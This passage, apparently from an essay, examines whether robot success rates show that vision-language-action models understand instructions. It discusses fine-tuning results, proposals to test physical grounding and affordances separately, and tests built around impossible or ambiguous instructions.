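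Further training helped less than Hou and Zhao had hoped. Training on one new task raised the model's success at it from 4% to 90%, but success was only 28% with five new tasks, and 4% when the training also included the 40 original tasks. They call this a fundamental challenge for such models, but their evidence is too thin to show that, because they adjusted a small set of added weights on a single graphics card, using at most about 4,100 demonstrations. They also cite an audit which found that fewer than 2% of the instructions in robot training data are linguistically unique. Far more varied instructions might well solve much of the problem, and their experiments don't rule this out.

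### What a robot's success shows

Robots keep getting better at their tasks. Suppose a robot packs car parts on a production line and succeeds 95 times out of 100. It must be very good at handling those parts, but the work is repetitive, and the parts in front of it probably make the task clear enough that the wording of an instruction hardly matters.

If a general-purpose language model controlled a robot and succeeded at 60 out of 100 varied tasks, that would be more promising evidence that it interprets instructions, because a model that has not practised one fixed task in each scene has to work out the task from the instruction. Still, the 40 failures could come from misunderstanding the instruction, misperceiving the scene or moving the robot incorrectly.

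Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is a general problem with success rates. A robot has to interpret the instruction and choose movements that suit the weight, friction and shape of the objects, and a single score doesn't separate the two abilities. RT-2, an early vision-language-action model from Google, sometimes went to the right object but let it roll away, which counts as a failure just as going to the wrong object would. The zeros in LangGap have the same weakness, since a robot that carried the bowl towards the stove and dropped it would score the same as one that put it on the plate. Recording where the robot went would help distinguish these failures.

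Chen and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time. Giving a robot different instructions for the same objects, as in LangGap, tests its understanding, while repeating an instruction with a heavier or more slippery object tests its physical skill. They also suggest instructions such as "pick up the heavier cup", with cups that look alike. Researchers could then score separately whether the robot chose the right cup and whether it lifted it properly.

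No robot could pass that test just by looking. It would have to lift or push both cups and compare them, which would connect "heavier" with how a cup behaves when handled. Roy's robot Ripley similarly linked "soft" to the resistance its gripper met. If a robot could do this with many unfamiliar pairs of objects, there would be good reason to say it had a grounded meaning for "heavier".

Chen and colleagues go further and argue that no model, however large, can learn about weight or friction from images and text. That claim is too strong. A picture doesn't show whether a suitcase is full, but people write a great deal about what is heavy and what slips, and GPT-4o came close to people at choosing substitute tools. Vision-language-action models also learn from a robot's movements. The argument about success rates is sound without this claim.

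Success can sometimes be informative. Khetarpal and colleagues proved, under some simplifying assumptions, that an agent which reliably achieves many different goals must encode an approximate model of what its afforded actions do. For a perfect planner, the typical error in this model is about 1/(2√n), where n is the number of steps the tasks require. That is 0.25 for four steps and 0.05 for a hundred. The proof requires success at varied tasks, so it doesn't apply to a robot that does one task per scene, however well it performs. Even if the proof did apply to a robot, it would show only that the robot can predict the results of its actions, and the robot could still have learned the words as labels.

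Robot tests also omit the kind of sentence that Glenberg and Robertson relied on most, which describes an action that cannot be carried out. Readers showed that they took account of affordances by rejecting the idea of a pillow full of water. Chen and colleagues note that current benchmarks contain only instructions that the robot can carry out, so they do not test whether it would reject an impossible one. SayCan as published would reject few instructions anyway, because it performs the skill with the highest score even when every score is low, unless "done" scores highest.

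A fairer test would be to put a sponge and a fork next to a spill and tell the robot to wipe it up, sometimes with the sponge and sometimes with the fork. A robot that tries to use the fork has understood which object the instruction refers to but has missed or disregarded what a fork can do. A robot that asks whether the speaker meant the sponge has used the affordances of both objects to interpret the request.
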